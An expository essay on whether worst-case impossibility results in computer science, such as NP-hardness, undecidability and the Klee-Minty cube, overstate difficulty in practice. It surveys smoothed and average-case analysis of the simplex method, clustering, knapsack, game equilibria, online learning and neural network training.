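# Do worst-case impossibility proofs overstate difficulty in typical cases?

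## What a worst-case impossibility proof says

A worst-case impossibility proof shows that no method can meet a stated goal on every input of a stated kind, or can do so within stated limits on time, data or error. The tradition dates from the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. In the 1970s computer scientists turned to what computers cannot do quickly, and found that many everyday tasks, including scheduling and routing, probably have no fast method that works on all inputs. Firms still often get good results on these tasks. Researchers have since proved theorems of the same form about learning, encryption and the checking of AI systems. For each theorem, readers have to ask whether the difficulty extends to the inputs people meet in practice.

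### Three measures of cost

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a computer can carry out. An input, or instance, is one concrete case for it to handle, such as a particular list to sort. Write cost(A, z) for what algorithm A spends on input z, usually in steps. Of almost any two algorithms, each wins on some inputs, so theorists compress the whole profile of costs into a single number. Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, treats the way of compressing it as a modelling choice. Three choices matter here:

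- Worst-case cost = max over z of cost(A, z), where z ranges over all inputs of a given size.
- Average-case cost = E[cost(A, z)], the expected cost when z comes from a stated probability distribution.
- Smoothed cost = max over z of E[cost(A, z + σg)], where g is random noise and σ sets its strength.

The smoothed measure is the longest expected running time an adversary can force by choosing an input that is then slightly altered at random. Spielman and Teng devised it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2008, first presented in 2001) to explain why the simplex method, an optimization procedure, is fast in practice but very slow on contrived inputs. The measure becomes the worst case as the noise level σ shrinks to zero, and an average case when the noise swamps the original input.

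A toy example shows how much worst-case, average-case and smoothed running times can differ. Suppose an algorithm accepts a million possible inputs, arranged in a ring. It takes 1,000 steps on every input except one, which takes a billion. The worst-case running time is therefore a billion steps. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is (999,999 × 1,000 + 1,000,000,000) / 1,000,000, or about 2,000 steps. For the smoothed running time, an adversary picks an input, which is then shifted at random by up to 50 places either way, with all 101 outcomes equally likely. The adversary's best choice is the bad input or any input within 50 places of it, which gives a 1 in 101 chance of landing on the bad input. The expected running time is then (100 × 1,000 + 1,000,000,000) / 101, or about 9.9 million steps.

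Now suppose there are a billion inputs in a ring, with a thousand slow ones side by side. The slow share is still one in a million, so the worst-case and average running times don't change. The smoothed running time rises, because an adversary who aims at the middle of the slow block always gets a slow input.

| Measure | One slow input in a million | A block of 1,000 slow inputs in a billion |
|---|---|---|
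| Worst-case | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Average-case | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Smoothed, shift of up to 50 places | 9,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Smoothed, shift of up to 5,000 places | 101,000 | 100,000,000 |

Small noise helps when bad inputs are isolated. In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeats Teng's image that nobody could build a slow example for the simplex method while wearing boxing gloves.

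Plain averages also have a weakness, because a few very slow inputs can dominate them. If the toy algorithm runs on a machine that needs the square of the original number of steps, an ordinary input takes a million steps and the bad one takes 10^18. The average jumps to about 10^12, a million times the running time on an ordinary input, though slow inputs are as rare as before. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, use an argument of this kind against expected running time as a test of efficiency. They also reject the median, since an algorithm that is impractically slow on 30% of inputs would pass. They adopt Leonid Levin's definition, which requires slower inputs to be rarer. The probability of a run longer than T steps must be at most p(n)/T^c, where n is the input size, c is a positive constant and p is a polynomial, meaning an expression built from fixed powers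 of n such as n² or n³.

### Four kinds of negative result

A bad input for one algorithm does not show that the task itself is hard, though people often cite one as if it did. Insertion sort builds a sorted list by placing one item at a time. Given 1,000 items in reverse order, a simple version compares each new item with all the earlier ones, making 499,500 comparisons in total. Merge sort, which sorts halves and then combines them, needs at most 8,977 comparisons for any list of that length.

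A lower bound for every algorithm is a much stronger result. A thousand distinct items can stand in 1000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders, and 2^k first reaches 1000! at k = 8,530. Every method that sorts by comparing items, including any not yet invented, therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons on some list. That list can differ from method to method. No single list requires that many comparisons from every method, because a method could begin by checking for that list, which takes 999 comparisons. Worst-case analysis uses what Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which the input is whichever one is worst for the chosen algorithm. He considers this a rather paranoid way to think about a computing task, except in security applications.

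Lower bounds that cover all algorithms are scarce for the tasks people care about, and most hardness results are conditional lower bounds, which depend on an unproved assumption. The usual assumption concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the input size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula comes out true. Checking one setting is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2^n possible settings.

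A reduction is a procedure that turns any solver for a problem Y into a solver for another problem X, typically by translating each input of X into an input of Y with the same answer. If the translation is fast, a fast solver for Y yields a fast solver for X, so if X is hard, Y is hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and chains of reductions from satisfiability have since shown that many problems in logistics, planning and graph theory are NP-hard.

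NP-hardness implies less than its reputation suggests. If P and NP differ, as nearly all specialists believe and nobody has proved, then every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. Those inputs may be a vanishing share of the total. Bogdanov and Trevisan distinguish worst-case hardness, where every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, from average-case hardness, where every efficient algorithm makes mistakes on a noticeable share of inputs under a stated distribution. Nobody knows how to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for NP as a whole. Even a proof that P and NP differ would leave open whether any problem in NP is hard on inputs that an efficient procedure can generate.

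Undecidability differs in that it rests on no unproven assumption and no time limit. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist, however much time it is allowed. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs plainly stop.

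### "For large enough inputs"

Complexity theory measures difficulty over infinite families of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines one running time as bounded by another if it is at most a constant multiple of the other for all input sizes n beyond some n₀. The definition puts no limit on n₀ or the constant, so a bound of this form implies nothing about inputs of size 50, 10,000, or any other size chosen in advance.

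The entry's examples show how badly the labels can mislead. An algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential and so officially infeasible, while one that takes n² steps counts as efficient. Yet the exponential algorithm is faster for every input size from 2 up to the crossover point, about 51 million, after which the n² algorithm is faster. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts that such cases are possible but replies that, in practice, algorithms with absurd exponents or absurdly small growth rates rarely turn up. Polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" often enough that theorists became comfortable equating the two, though he considers it an open question why the match is so good. His reply supports a rule of thumb, but a claim about a particular input size still needs its own evidence.

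### Typical inputs need a distribution

A typical input is one of the kind met in use. Averaging over typical inputs requires a probability distribution, which is a factual claim that can be wrong. Aaronson admits that it is hard to explain what people mean by the instances that normally arise in practice. Choosing inputs uniformly at random does not solve this problem. Spielman and Teng quote the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with a "typical" one, since random matrices have special properties of their own.

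Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a fast procedure solves the halting problem for almost all programs, meaning that the share of n-state programs it answers correctly approaches 100% as n grows. Their programs run on an idealized computer whose memory tape has a left end, and almost every randomly written program soon moves its reading head off that end, which a short simulation detects. The theorem is correct but of no use to software engineers, because they don't write programs at random.

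At the opposite extreme, there is a distribution that makes the average case as hard as the worst case. It gives an input more weight the shorter the computer program that can print it. If a fast algorithm for a decidable problem errs, a short program can find and print the first input of length n on which it does, so that input receives substantial weight. Bogdanov and Trevisan present the resulting theorem, due to Levin and in this form to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi: any decidable problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves with a small enough error rate under this distribution has a polynomial-time algorithm that is right on every input. Average-case difficulty therefore depends heavily on the choice of distribution.

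Smoothed analysis needs less information about the inputs, but it also makes assumptions about them. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that in most practical linear programs, the optimization problems the simplex method solves, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, whereas the usual noise model makes every entry non-zero. In his lecture slides *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden sensibly recommends using the plain average when the distribution is known in detail and stable, and nobody needs a general-purpose method. When knowledge is partial, he suggests judging an algorithm by its worst expected performance across a set of plausible distributions.

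### How later work can change a result

A correct proof stays correct, but its bearing on practice can change. One way is to consider a different distribution of inputs. If the task turns out to be feasible on random or slightly perturbed inputs, the worst-case result has been softened, because a useful version of the task can still be done.

Weakening the goal can also get around an impossibility result. In the vertex cover problem, the task is to pick the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a simple method picks at most twice as many points as necessary. It takes any link that no chosen point touches, chooses both of its ends, and repeats until every link has a chosen end. The links it takes share no points, and any solution must contain at least one end of each, so even the best solution needs at least half as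 many points as the method picks. Kurt Gödel described a similar way around undecidability in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. No procedure decides whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but a computer can always decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying them all. The obvious search is slow, though, since it runs through about 2^n candidates. Roughgarden notes that for many problems even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find, so weakening the goal doesn't always help.

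Work on random inputs can also confirm the difficulty. In sorting, for example, the counting argument above also applies to the average. Every comparison method needs at least 8,529 comparisons on average to sort randomly ordered lists of 1,000 items, one fewer than the worst-case bound. Stronger confirmation comes from a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, a proof that anyone who could solve random inputs could solve every input of some problem. Aaronson cites the discrete logarithm, a calculation that some encryption relies on, as a problem known to be as hard on random inputs as on the hardest ones. Whether any NP-complete problem has this property was a major open question when he wrote.

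A conditional lower bound also carries the risk that its assumption is false. Some of these bounds assume something stronger than P ≠ NP, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that a restricted form of satisfiability needs exponential time. If an assumption is disproved, the bounds that depend on it lose their support, but the problems do not immediately become easy. Someone still has to find a faster algorithm, and it may beat the old ones only at input sizes nobody uses.

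## Optimization problems whose bad inputs vanish under small noise

George Dantzig introduced the simplex method in 1947 to solve linear programs, and solvers still rely on it. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of d variables while keeping n other weighted sums within fixed limits. In symbols, it maximizes c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x lists the variables and A, b and c hold the data.

Suppose a workshop earns 20 dollars on a chair and 30 on a table. A chair takes one hour of carpentry and three of finishing, and a table takes two hours of each. The week has 40 hours for carpentry and 60 for finishing. The possible plans form a four-sided region whose corners are no production (0 dollars), 20 chairs (400), 20 tables (600), and 10 chairs with 15 tables (650). If a linear program has a best plan, some corner of the region achieves it, so the simplex method checks only corners. It starts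 at one, moves along an edge to a neighbour that earns more, and stops when no neighbour earns more. Each move is called a pivot. Here the method can reach the best plan in two pivots, going from no production to 20 tables and then to 10 chairs with 15 tables.

With more variables, the region becomes a many-dimensional polyhedron, and a corner may have several better neighbours. The simplex method uses a pivot rule to choose which one to move to. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, reports that users saw from the start that the method solved practical problems in a number of steps no more than a modest multiple of the number of variables.

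### The Klee-Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which Dantzig's original pivot rule takes exponentially many steps. Bach and colleagues use a version that works against another common rule, Bland's. The region is a slightly squashed cube. The first variable lies between 0 and 1, each later variable x_j lies between x_{j−1}/4 and 1 − x_{j−1}/4, and the goal is to maximize the last one. On this cube, Bland's rule changes the lowest-numbered variable that improves the objective. With three variables, starting from (0, 0, 0), it takes this route:

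| Pivot | Variable changed | Corner reached (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (1, 1/4, 1/16) |
| 2 | x₂ | (1, 3/4, 3/16) |
| 3 | x₁ | (0, 1, 1/4) |
| 4 | x₃ | (0, 1, 3/4) |
| 5 | x₁ | (1, 3/4, 13/16) |
| 6 | x₂ | (1, 1/4, 15/16) |
| 7 | x₁ | (0, 0, 1) |

The rule visits all eight corners, although changing x₃ first would have reached the answer in one pivot. In higher dimensions, the rule likewise visits every corner of the bottom face, crosses to the top face, and visits its corners in reverse order. If the cube with d − 1 variables takes 2^(d−1) − 1 pivots, the cube with d variables takes twice that plus one, which is 2^d − 1. With 50 variables, a computer making a million pivots a second would need about 36 years.

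For almost every major pivot rule, researchers later found programs that require exponentially many steps, but some other rule might still be fast on every program. No rule can take fewer steps than the shortest route along the edges, so whether a fast rule exists depends on the polyhedron's diameter, the largest number of edges that the shortest route between two corners can require. Early in the field's history, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges always suffice. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5% and did not refute the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter.

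*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the weaker conjecture in November 2026. The proof rules out a polynomial worst-case bound for any simplex method that visits only exact corners. Huiberts says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result has little practical importance. According to an AI system that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and commercial solvers don't visit only exact corners.

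Linear programming itself is not hard in the worst case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. It encloses the solutions in a large ellipsoid, cuts away more than half of it, draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest, and repeats. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced an algorithm that moves through the interior of the feasible region, and later versions of it now compete with the simplex method. In these algorithms the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI removed that dependence in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm.

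Klee and Minty's bound therefore applied to the simplex method, not to linear programming itself. It was also a poor guide to which method to use. The ellipsoid method has a better worst-case guarantee, but Wright notes that its worst-case running time turned out to be typical, which made it much slower than the simplex method in practice.

### Random programs

Karl Heinz Borgwardt gave the first polynomial bound on the simplex method's average running time in the late 1970s. He drew each constraint independently from a distribution that favours no direction. When that distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), the expected number of corners on the relevant path grows like d^(3/2) √(log n), according to the survey of results in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025).

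Mordecai Haimovich and Ilan Adler independently studied a different model, in which an adversary fixes the constraints and the direction of each inequality is then flipped at random. The expected number of steps from the worst corner to the best was linear. This result did not at first give an algorithm, since nobody had shown how to find either corner, but later work turned it into algorithms with quadratic bounds.

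These theorems made the 1972 result less of a concern for random programs, but real programs have a recognizable structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng also point out that the programs close to any particular real one make up an exponentially small part of Borgwardt's distribution, so the method could be slow on all of them with little effect on the average.

### Why noise shortens the path

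Smoothed analysis closes that gap by considering one small neighbourhood of inputs at a time. For linear programs, it scales the rows to length at most 1, then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of A and b. Spielman and Teng proved that, whatever program the adversary picks, a version of the simplex method has expected running time polynomial in n, d and 1/σ.

Their version uses the shadow vertex rule, which Borgwardt had also studied. The rule needs two objectives, the real one and an auxiliary one for which the starting corner is already best. It starts with the auxiliary objective, gradually blends in the real one, and moves to a new corner whenever the current one stops being best for the blend. Projecting the polyhedron onto the plane containing the two objectives gives a polygon, called the shadow. Every corner the rule visits appears as a corner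 of the shadow, so the number of pivots is limited by the shadow's number of edges.

The turns at the corners of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so if every turn is at least one degree, the polygon has at most 360 corners. A shadow with exponentially many corners must therefore have some that are almost flat. An almost flat corner requires a near-exact coincidence among the constraints that meet there, which random noise makes unlikely.

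This idea was hard to prove because most corners of a polyhedron could be sharp while the method kept visiting the flat ones. The shadow vertex rule helps because a corner lies on its path exactly when that corner is best for some combination of the two objectives. The proof can therefore estimate how likely such a corner is to be flat without following the algorithm step by step. Other pivot rules have no comparable description, which is why nearly all the theory concerns the shadow vertex rule, even though solvers seldom use it.

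The noise also has to be large enough to remove the bad inputs. Spielman and Teng observe that the classic bad programs remain bad under exponentially small perturbations. In the cube above with 50 variables, the first pivot raises the objective by 4^(−49), about 3 × 10^(−30), and noise much smaller than that would leave the long path in place.

### From σ^(−30) to σ^(−1/2)

The first theorem's estimate for the number of pivots grew like σ^(−30) d^55 n^86, ignoring logarithms. The bound on the shadow was much smaller, at about n d³/σ^6. The larger exponents came from the search for a starting corner, where the plane of projection depends on the noisy program itself. To handle that dependence, the proof applied the shadow bound with the noise level reduced to about σ^5/(d^8.5 n^14). Because the shadow bound divides by the sixth power of the noise level, this reduction alone gives σ^(−30) d^51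 n^84, and the remaining factors raise the powers of d and n further.

Later researchers improved both parts. Amit Deshpande, Roman Vershynin, Daniel Dadush, Yin Tat Lee and Xinzhi Zhang contributed to the following sequence of bounds on the shadow. For each bound, the sequence shows the term that depends most strongly on noise.

| Work | Bound on corners of the shadow |
|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2004 | σ^(−6) d³ n |
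| Deshpande and Spielman, 2005 | σ^(−2) d n² log n |
| Vershynin, 2009 | σ^(−4) d³ |
| Dadush and Huiberts, 2018 | σ^(−2) d² √(log n) |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) log(n)^(7/4) |
| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) log(n)^(7/4) |

Bach and Huiberts improved the bound by choosing the auxiliary objective at random. Earlier proofs had to use the noise in the constraints to show that the plane of projection wasn't badly aligned with the polyhedron, which added a factor of 1/σ to the bound. A random plane avoids the problem. The last expression in the table also bounds the number of pivots in their complete algorithm, again for small σ.

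For 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors, the 2004 bound on pivots is about 10^488 and the 2025 bound is about a billion. The 2004 bound is useless because a polyhedron of this size has at most about 10^140 corners to visit. The 2025 bound is still far above the few hundred or few thousand pivots that users see on problems of this size.

No simplex method can improve on the exponent −1/2. Bach and colleagues illustrate the obstacle in two dimensions with a nearly round region. Suppose a path must go halfway around a circle of radius 1 along straight edges that stay outside the circle but within a distance η of it. By Pythagoras, an edge can be at most about 2√(2η) long. The half circle has length π, so the path needs roughly 1.1/√η edges, or about 1,100 when η is one millionth. Noise of size σ still allows a region that is round to within about σ. Bach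 and Huiberts proved a matching result for noisy programs. With high probability, the shortest route between some pair of corners needs a number of edges at least proportional to σ^(−1/2) d^(1/2) ln(4/σ)^(−1/4). Their programs have about (4/σ)^d constraints, or 10^26 with 10 variables and σ = 0.01, so this lower bound is itself a worst-case result that does not arise in practice.

### The objection that real programs are not noisy

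Critics of the smoothed explanation accept the theorem and ask what the noise represents. Bach and colleagues take up three readings.

On the first reading, the theorem shows that bad programs are isolated. But the noise also makes zero coefficients non-zero, and most coefficients are zero in both the classic bad programs and real ones. Spielman and Teng anticipated this objection and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. That change doesn't eliminate the Klee-Minty cube as a bad case, at least for Bland's rule. The long path remains when each coefficient of 1/4 is replaced by any number between 0 and 1/2, even if the replacements differ, so the path is still exponential under moderate noise on the non-zero entries. This counterexample covers only one pivot rule and doesn't settle whether the shadow vertex rule is fast under noise that preserves zeros.

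A second reading, that the noise represents rounding error, conflicts with the advice in solver manuals. The smoothed bounds improve as the noise grows, so this reading would suggest rounding data more coarsely. The manuals instead recommend high-precision data, because it tends to make solvers faster.

The third possibility is measurement error, but real coefficients depend on one another. In one constraint of a benchmark program called PILOT4, the coefficients look like arbitrary decimals, such as −15.79081. Yet changing them independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients evidently satisfy relations that independent noise destroys.

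These objections weaken the inference from "fast near every program" to "fast on the programs people write", though they don't affect the mathematics. In response, Bach and colleagues read the source code of two open-source solvers, Glop and HiGHS, studied the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. They call the approach by-the-book analysis because its assumptions come from textbooks, code and measurements.

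Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, usually up to about one millionth, because computer arithmetic is inexact. This tolerance alone stops the cube above from being a hard case. Increasing x₁ at the start improves the objective by 4^(−(d−1)) per unit, which is less than one millionth once there are 11 variables, so a solver with the usual tolerance would ignore the improvement. Solvers also add small random numbers to the limits or the objective. Developers had long known that this helps, and that larger perturbations often help more, but had no theory to explain why.

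In the resulting theorem, the solver itself adds the noise. It perturbs only the limits b, by an amount η tied to its tolerance, and leaves the matrix unchanged, including its zeros. The expected number of pivots is then at most a constant times √(M d³ ln(n)/η), times a slowly growing logarithmic factor. M is the mean width of the feasible region, its average extent over all directions. Since a large M would make the bound useless, the team measured it on two benchmark collections. In MIPLIB 2017, the mean width was below 10,000 for 165 programs and larger for 12. The older NETLIB programs were often wider, perhaps because they were poorly scaled.

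This is a better explanation than Gaussian noise on every entry, but it is still incomplete. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, whereas most solvers use the steepest edge rule, which nobody knows how to analyse in this way. It also predicts that making the tolerance 100 times stricter could multiply the running time by ten, but the team knows of no report of an effect that large. The formula's constants are also so large that it allows over a trillion pivots for a problem with 1,000 variables, 2,000 constraints, a region as wide as a unit cube and a tolerance of one millionth.

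The later disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that a method confined to exact corners cannot have a polynomial worst-case bound, but one that perturbs its limits has such a bound in terms of M, η and the size of the program. Huiberts concludes that perturbing the limits, as solvers do, provably speeds up the simplex method.

### Clustering and packing

Researchers have since applied smoothed analysis to many other algorithms, and learning theorists have adapted it to data that arrive one item at a time. The k-means method for clustering is a close parallel to the simplex method. It divides n points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating until nothing changes. It usually stops quickly in practice, but Andrea Vattani constructed sets of points in the plane on which it takes exponentially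 many rounds.

David Arthur, Bodo Manthey and Heiko Röglin proved in 2009 that adding Gaussian noise to the points reduces the expected number of k-means rounds to a polynomial in n and 1/σ. Every round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, so a very long run requires many tiny improvements. These occur only when centres hardly move or points lie almost exactly halfway between two centres, and noise makes such coincidences rare. The exponents are again very large, with n and k each raised to the 34th power, so the theorem explains why long runs are fragile but doesn't help predict running times. It also covers only speed. The grouping k-means produces may not be the best one, and finding the best is NP-hard.

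The knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, is NP-hard, but smoothing makes it tractable. A standard algorithm adds the items one at a time and keeps a list of every set for which no other set is both lighter and more valuable. If each item has twice the weight and twice the value of the previous one, a heavier set is always more valuable, so the list grows to include all 2^n sets of n items.

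René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2003 that random variation in the values keeps the expected length of the list polynomial. In a later version, which they proved with Röglin, the adversary chooses each item's weight and an interval of width σ within the range 0 to 1, and the item's value is drawn at random from that interval. For n items, the expected number of sets on the list is then at most n²/σ + 1. The proof divides the possible total values, from 0 to n, into n/w narrow windows of width w. Each window has at most an nw/σ chance of containing a set on the list, and multiplying by the number of windows gives n²/σ. With 30 items and σ = 0.01, the bound is 90,001, compared with more than a billion sets in the doubling example.

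Beier and Vöcking also showed that, for a broad class of problems made up of yes-or-no choices, an exact solution takes polynomial smoothed time exactly when a randomized algorithm can solve the problem quickly as long as the numbers in the input are small. Knapsack meets this condition because its difficulty comes from very large or very precise numbers. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so noise on the distances cannot make the best tour easy to find unless all of NP has fast randomized algorithms. Finding a good tour is easier. Bach and Huiberts list a popular method for this, which improves a tour by swapping two links, as one of the successes of smoothed analysis.

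### Games that stay hard

The clearest failure concerns finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, a task that seemed closely related to the simplex method. Each player chooses among n options, and two tables give the payoffs for every pair of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time. John Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists.

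The usual algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, pivots from corner to corner much as the simplex method does. It is also often fast in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel found games on which it takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng conjectured that, like the simplex method, it would run in polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the input.

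Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng produced strong evidence against this in 2006. Their argument starts by supposing that noise changes each payoff by at most σ. If players use an equilibrium of the noisy game in the original game, none of them can gain more than 2σ by switching strategy, since the noise can misstate the old and new payoffs by σ each. Anyone with a fast algorithm for noisy games could therefore find an approximate equilibrium of any game by adding noise to it and running the algorithm.

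Chen, Deng and Teng then proved that approximate equilibria are hard to find too, even when the permitted gain shrinks only as fast as a fixed power of 1/n. The hardness is relative to PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may lie at the end of an exponentially long path. If no randomized algorithm can solve PPAD's hardest problems in polynomial time, then no algorithm finds two-player equilibria in smoothed polynomial time. This lower bound is conditional, but it covers all algorithms, whereas the Klee-Minty cube showed only that particular pivot rules can be slow.

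The original result used noise that shrinks as the game grows, so there was still hope that larger noise would make the problem easier. In 2020, Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Aviad Rubinstein removed much of that hope by extending the hardness result to noise of constant size.

Equilibria are easy to find in completely random games, however. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that such a game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few options, so a search through small combinations of options finds it quickly. Averaging over random games would therefore make equilibria look easy to compute, even though games that combine designed structure with substantial noise can still be hard.

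## Learning problems when the data are not chosen by an adversary

A learner sees only examples and has to predict the rest, whereas an optimization algorithm receives its whole input before it starts. Worst-case theorems about learning therefore let an adversary choose the examples, their order, and the rule behind them. Researchers later removed some of these choices or asked less of the learner, and the outcome depended heavily on which change they made.

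### Guessing a threshold

Suppose a learner has to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into "low" and "high" based on an unknown threshold. In each round it sees a number, makes a prediction, and then learns the right answer. Theorists call this online learning because the data arrive one item at a time.

An adversary can make every prediction wrong. It first shows the learner 1/2. If the learner predicts "high", the adversary answers "low", which means the threshold lies above 1/2. It then shows 3/4, contradicts the prediction again, and keeps halving the interval in which the threshold could lie. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 errors, yet every threshold in an interval of width 2^(−20), about one millionth, fits all the answers. The adversary can continue forever. Predicting at random only halves the expected number of errors, since the adversary can choose its answers by coin flips.

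The task is easy if the numbers come independently from one distribution. The learner can err only when a new number falls between the highest known "low" and the lowest known "high", which makes it the closest number so far to the threshold on its side. At most two of the first n numbers are the closest on their side, and all n are equally likely to arrive last, so the chance of an error in round n is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 30 expected errors.

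The VC dimension of a set of rules, introduced by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger one "low". A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random examples. The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, is the largest number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while some rule still fits all the answers, and it is infinite for thresholds.

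Part of that infinity comes from unlimited precision. If the numbers lie on a grid of 1,048,575 points, only 2^20 thresholds are distinguishable. A learner that predicts by majority vote among the thresholds consistent with the data so far eliminates at least half of them with each error, so it errs at most 20 times.

In *Online Learning* (2011), Alexander Rakhlin and colleagues asked whether random perturbation would also make such problems learnable. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty gave a nearly complete answer in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021). In each round of their model, the adversary picks a distribution and a number is drawn from it. The distribution's density may be at most 1/σ times the uniform density, so the number falls in any set A with probability at most U(A)/σ, where U(A) is the set's share of the whole range.

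With σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate all its probability on an interval as narrow as 0.01, but no narrower. Suppose the interval still in doubt has width 2^(−20). An unrestricted adversary can pick a point inside it every round. Under the cap, the chance that a point lands there is at most 2^(−20)/0.01, or about 1 in 10,500, so the expected number of errors over the next thousand rounds is below 0.1.

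The theorem covers a harder game, in which the answers need not follow any threshold. It bounds the learner's regret, meaning its errors in excess of those that the best fixed rule would have made. For T rounds and VC dimension d, the expected regret is at most about

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

ignoring constants and very slowly growing factors. For thresholds, a million rounds and σ = 0.01, this comes to about 4,300 errors, compared with about 500,000 against an adversary without the cap. Lowering σ to one millionth raises the figure only to about 5,300, because σ appears inside a logarithm. The bounds for the simplex method grow much faster as the noise shrinks.

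The adversary in this game may also choose each distribution after seeing all earlier numbers and predictions. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), by the same three researchers, had left open whether such an adversary could defeat every learner even when the VC dimension is finite. For each of the adversary's numbers, their 2021 proof generates 3,000 uniformly random ones in such a way that the adversary's number is nearly always among them. For σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the chance of even one exception is below one in ten million. So if no tiny interval contains too many of the uniform numbers, none contains too many of the adversary's.

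A density cap alone does not make every online problem easier than its worst case. Haghtalab and colleagues also studied a task in which vectors arrive one at a time and the algorithm gives each a plus or minus sign to keep the running total small. Under a loose cap, an adversary can still force the total to grow about as fast as in the worst case. The total stays small if the distributions are also spread equally in every direction.

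Making few errors also doesn't guarantee that a learner runs fast. The learner in the proof keeps a weight for every rule on a finite list that approximates the full set. The list has at most (41/ε)^d rules, where ε is the precision of the approximation and d is the VC dimension. That bound is about 4 million thresholds in the example above, and it would be about 10^132 rules at the same precision if the VC dimension were 20. The theorem improves on the worst-case result about errors, but it leaves open how fast a learner can run.

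### Training neural networks

Running time is the main difficulty with neural networks. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. Training a network means finding weights that fit labelled examples. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with three nodes. In their network, two hidden nodes each output one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold, and an output node combines the results.

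The core of the proof is a reduction from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of dividing items into two groups so that none of several given sets lies entirely in one group. The reduction turns each item into an example labelled "no", with a 1 in that item's position and 0s elsewhere. It turns each given set into an example labelled "yes", with 1s in its members' positions and 0s elsewhere, and adds an all-zero example, also labelled "yes".

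Suppose the output node answers yes only when both hidden nodes do. For each item, at least one hidden node must then reject the item's example, so the items can be sorted into two groups by which node rejects them. A node that accepts the all-zero example but rejects several items separately gives each of them a weight beyond the node's limit, so it also rejects the sum of their examples. Since the network has to accept every set's example, no set can lie entirely in one group. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid split.

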